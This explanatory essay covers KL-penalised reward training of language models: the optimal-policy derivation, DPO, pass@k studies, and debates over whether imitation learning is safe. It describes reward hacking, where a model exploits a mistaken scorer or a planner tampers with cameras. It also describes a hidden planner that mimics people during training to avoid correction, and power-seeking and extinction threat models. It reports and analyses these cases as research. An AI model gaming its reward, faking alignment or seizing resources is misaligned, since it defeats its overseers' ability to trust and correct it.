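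The usual remedy is to subtract the reversed KL penalty from the expected reward. For an answer x with reward r(x), the model then maximises

J = Σ π(x) r(x) − β Σ π(x) log(π(x)/π₀(x))

The optimum has an exact formula, which follows in three steps:

1. Replace r(x) with β log exp(r(x)/β), which is the same number. The two sums then combine into J = −β Σ π(x) log[π(x) / (π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β))].
2. Let Z be the sum of π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) over all answers, and define π\*(x) = π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z. Dividing by Z makes these probabilities add up to 1.
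3. Substitute π\* into the expression for J. The result is J = β log Z − β KL(π, π\*), where KL(π, π\*) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies.

The term β log Z does not depend on π, and the divergence is zero only when π equals π\*. The best policy is therefore π\*, which is the original probability of each answer multiplied by exp(reward/β) and then normalised. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives this proof and notes that the result was already well known.

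Suppose there are only two answers, A and B. The original model gives A a probability of 0.8 and B a probability of 0.2, and the rewards are 0 for A and 1 for B.

| Penalty weight β | exp(1/β) | Best probability of B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.11 | 0.216 |
| 1 | 2.72 | 0.405 |
| 0.5 | 7.39 | 0.649 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 0.9998 |

As β grows without limit, the probability of B returns to 0.2 and the reward has no effect. As β approaches 0, the probability of B approaches 1, its value for a pure reward maximiser. If several answers share the highest reward, their probabilities keep their original proportions as β approaches 0.

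If the original probability of B is 0, it stays 0 for every β, but a tiny probability can become large. If B starts at one in a million and β is 0.05, the best policy chooses B 99.8% of the time. But a real learner must first sample B to discover its reward, which would take a million attempts on average. The formula describes the best policy, which training may not reach. It also does not apply to Miłosz and colleagues' main method, because their KL penalty takes the two distributions in the opposite order.

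### Reward as evidence

Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayes' rule. The original model is the prior, exp(r(x)/β) is the evidence and π\* is the updated belief. In the table, β = 1 has the same effect as evidence that is 2.72 times as likely if B is correct as if A is correct. On this view, a language model trained with a KL penalty is still a predictor, but it predicts text as if the text were known to score well.

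The interpretation also connects reward training with the Decision Transformer. Suppose the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure. As β approaches 0, π\* becomes the original model's distribution restricted to successful answers. A return-conditioned predictor is meant to produce the same distribution when the user asks for success. Sampling from the original model and discarding failures also produces it.

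The two methods differ when the reward depends partly on luck, as in the earlier gamble. The reward objective compares answers by their average reward, so it would favour the safe choice, whereas conditioning on the highest return selects the gamble.

Korbak and colleagues go further and argue that reinforcement learning is a poor framework for this kind of training. Maximising reward alone leads to collapse, while some methods that fit a target distribution without maximising reward work about as well as training with a KL penalty. They conclude that training with the penalty succeeds because it fits a distribution. But the target still depends on the reward. If every answer had the same reward, π\* would equal π₀ and training would change nothing.

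They also acknowledge that their account offers little guidance on choosing settings and does not explain why the average reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence in one set of experiments. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) also treat training with a KL penalty as one way to condition a predictor, but they are unsure whether that is the best description of models trained on human feedback.

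### Reading a language model as a Q-function

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, apply similar mathematics to *tokens*, the words or parts of words that a model outputs one at a time. The state is the text so far and the action is the next token. Under a KL penalty, the best policy is

π(a | s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/β), with V(s) = β log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/β)

Here Q is a *soft* action value, which includes the penalty in the return, and the model samples an action instead of always taking the one with the highest value. A language model already calculates its probabilities this way from raw scores called *logits*. With β = 1, logits of 2 and 1 give V = 2.31 and probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. Rafailov and colleagues therefore conclude that any language model's logits are the optimal soft action values for some reward function.

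This conclusion applies even to a model that was never trained on reward, because one can always work backwards from its logits to rewards that would make them optimal. A model that imitates weak chess players is optimal for a reward that favours playing like them. Rafailov and colleagues note that the implied rewards may be irregular. The result therefore does not show that an ordinary language model pursues a recognisable goal.

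It is more useful for explaining *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers that people have compared. Rearranging the formula for π\* gives

r(x) = β log(π\*(x)/π₀(x)) + β log Z

The last term is the same for both answers to a question, so subtracting one reward from the other cancels it. In the example with β = 1, the probabilities of 0.405 for B and 0.595 for A give a difference of log(0.405/0.2) − log(0.595/0.8) = 1, which is the true difference in reward. The standard model of preferences then predicts that a person will prefer B with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 73%.

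DPO adjusts the language model until these predicted preferences fit the recorded ones. It uses a classification loss, as an ordinary predictor does, but if the preference model's assumptions hold, the result is the best policy for the reward behind the preferences. The comparisons must cover the relevant answers, because a preference between two recorded answers gives no direct information about a third.

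Learning ordinary action values requires more changes to a language model. *Q-SFT* (2024) describes value learning as very different from next-token prediction, and says the common solution is to add output layers with newly initialised weights. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) instead trains the logits themselves as action values. Its model finds paths through a network of points, and receives a reward for reaching the target and a penalty for moving between unconnected points.

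### New abilities or more reliable old ones

Reward training might teach a language model to solve new problems or make it more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. Researchers distinguish these effects using *pass@k*, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts.

Suppose a model solves each of two problems in 5% of attempts. Training raises the rate to 60% on one problem and lowers it to 0% on the other. The average success rate for a single attempt rises from 5% to 30%, but pass@256 falls from almost 100% to 50%.

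Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The reward-trained models solved more problems when given a few attempts at each, but the original models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. In a separate training run, success on a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5% on the training problems, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

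Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the models' correct answers to the hardest problems they had solved in one set of school mathematics questions. The original model had at least one correct line of reasoning for 24 of 25 problems, and the reward-trained model for 23 of 25. The pattern also held in programming, where guessing a program that passes every test is nearly impossible. The trained model's less varied output explains only part of the gap, because making it as random as the original's did not close the gap.

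They also checked how likely the original model considered the trained model's solutions. For two competition problems, the original model would readily have produced these solutions itself. Two problems is a very small sample, but the result fits the broader comparison. A model that learned to predict a stronger model's written reasoning improved at every number of attempts. In these experiments, learning to predict better data widened the range of problems a model could solve, while reward training did not.

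The method of training suggests a reason. Many current methods sample a group of answers to the same problem and compare each answer's reward with the group's average. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, give the usual formula for the advantage of answer i as

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average r) / (standard deviation of r + a small constant)

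If one answer in a group of eight is correct, it has an advantage of about 2.6 and each of the others about −0.4. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the reward. All eight are wrong in 92% of groups when the success rate per attempt is 1%, and in 99% of groups when it is 0.1%. Chessformer's rare winning moves had a similar disadvantage, but they could still receive small updates whenever self-play sampled them.

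Cai and colleagues tried to overcome this limit. They used 256 attempts per problem to find problems at or just beyond the edge of a model's ability, and gave the model a teacher's written reasoning for 20 of these problems. Then they trained the model on reward, and repeated the cycle three times. Across five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, this raised average pass@256 on three mathematics benchmarks by 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary reward training lowered it by 0.5 points.

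This shows that a training process that includes reward can extend a model's range. But the teacher's reasoning added outside information, so the gain is not evidence that reward alone can do so. Cai and colleagues cite other replies to Yue and colleagues that are more favourable to reward. Some evaluate the reasoning as well as the final answer, and one reports that longer, carefully controlled training can expand a model's abilities.

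Part of the dispute is about what counts as new. If training raises a success rate from one in 100,000 to one in two, a test with 256 attempts will almost certainly record a new ability, although under the formula for π\* the training reweighted an answer that the original model could already produce. Whether the ability is new or reweighted hardly matters to someone who needs a solution at the first attempt. Yue and colleagues tested openly available models with up to 32 billion parameters, and left open whether much more training would change the result.

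### Exploiting a score

A reward is usually an imperfect measure of what people want. Korbak and colleagues point out that people disagree about which answers are better. In two studies, pairs of annotators agreed in 68% and 72% of cases. A network trained on their judgements can also give undeservedly high scores to some unusual texts, and a language model trained on those scores can learn to produce them.

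The formula for π\* shows how this can happen. Suppose the original model gives an ordinary wrong answer with probability 0.799, the right answer with probability 0.2 and a trick answer with probability 0.001. The scoring network correctly assigns 0 to the ordinary wrong answer and 1 to the right answer, but mistakenly assigns 2 to the trick answer.

| Penalty weight β | Right answer | Trick answer | Average score |
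|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 0.5% | 0.41 |
| 0.3 | 78% | 11% | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.9% | 99% | 1.99 |

Weakening the penalty helps at first, because the right answer gains more than the trick does. Weakening it past a certain point does harm, but the average score keeps rising, so a developer who watched only that score would choose the worst of the three models.

In practice, an automatic check of the final answer leaves a smaller gap of the same kind. Yue and colleagues also read the solutions to the hardest problems in a mathematics competition. The reward-trained model had reached the right answer on six of them, but for two of those six, none of its solutions had correct reasoning. A reward for the final answer treats such solutions as successes. The original model had the same fault in one of six clear cases, so these numbers do not show that reward training made the fault more common.

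A system can exploit a score even if its predictor never trained on reward. Hubinger and colleagues discuss an earlier example in which a model predicts what cameras will show, and a planner picks the action predicted to put the largest number of happy people on camera. The planner may choose an action that interferes with the cameras so that people only look happy. This can happen even when the model's predictions are completely accurate, because the planner maximises how many people appear happy on camera, not how many are happy.

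### Whether copying a planner creates one

Some researchers worry that a predictor could acquire goals of its own without any reward. David Krueger's *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019) argues as follows:

1. People plan when they make decisions, so a flexible model that imitates them well should learn something close to a planning process.
2. The model probably won't learn exactly the right process.
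3. It may therefore learn to plan for somewhat different ends, and a planner of that kind could seek power or resources as a means to them.

For example, a person may plan only a limited time ahead, or want only a limited amount of something, while the model learns a version without the limit. Krueger says he is very uncertain how much this matters. He adds that small errors may be harmless, that the person may rely on information the model lacks, and that developers could choose models less able to plan.

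The chess networks give some support to the first step, because a network trained to copy a search can look ahead internally. But they show no sign of planning for anything beyond the game.

Cohen and Hutter (*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, 2025) reply to Krueger and to five other arguments that an advanced imitator of people could cause human extinction. Their basic objection is that no person has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept extinction if they did. A system that took control and allowed extinction would therefore be a very poor imitation, and better training should make such behaviour less likely.

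Cohen and Hutter restate Krueger's argument as the claim that "do this optimally" is often a simpler description of behaviour than "do this as a person would". They object that a predictor has to account for all its data, and that a model that acts like a person in most situations but plans optimally in a few would be needlessly complicated. Even very careful human work is easy to distinguish from a plan that first seizes all available resources. If a small change to the model would make it fit the data better, training will probably find that change.

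This reply works best against errors that affect behaviour in the training data. Krueger's example needs less than optimal planning, and its error may not affect behaviour in that data. Suppose every recorded task lasts two steps. A person who plans two steps ahead and one who plans a thousand steps ahead make the same choices in all of them, so a learner cannot determine from the records which kind of planner to copy. A preference for simple models might lead it to either one. Cohen and Hutter could answer that records of human life include many long tasks, which reduces the problem but does not prove that it disappears.

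Cohen and Hutter also consider an imitator with a hidden planner that copies people during training only to avoid correction, then pursues its own ends. They give two reasons to doubt that this would happen. First, the planner would need to believe that its outputs affect a world that continues after the current calculation, although its task gives it no reason to. Second, its only useful contribution during training would be to approve the output of the part that imitates people. A constant "yes" would do this equally well, so training should gradually replace the planner. They call the second argument inconclusive because it depends on the network's design.

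Their case also assumes that people produced the data. Hubinger and colleagues give more weight to the danger that a predictor will imitate other AI systems, perhaps without its users realising. They think that a pure predictor would not try to seize resources to improve its predictions, but that it might output the actions of a system that would.

Cohen and Hutter limit their conclusion to imitation and see a much greater danger in agents that plan over the long term to maximise reward. A predictor later trained on reward lies between these cases, and the KL penalty affects how far that training moves it from the original model. Suppose the original model gives a disastrous action a probability of one in a billion, and the reward mistakenly gives that action 1 and all others 0. If the penalty's weight, β, is 0.1, the best policy takes the action about twice in 100,000 times. If β is 0.05,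 it takes the action about a third of the time.
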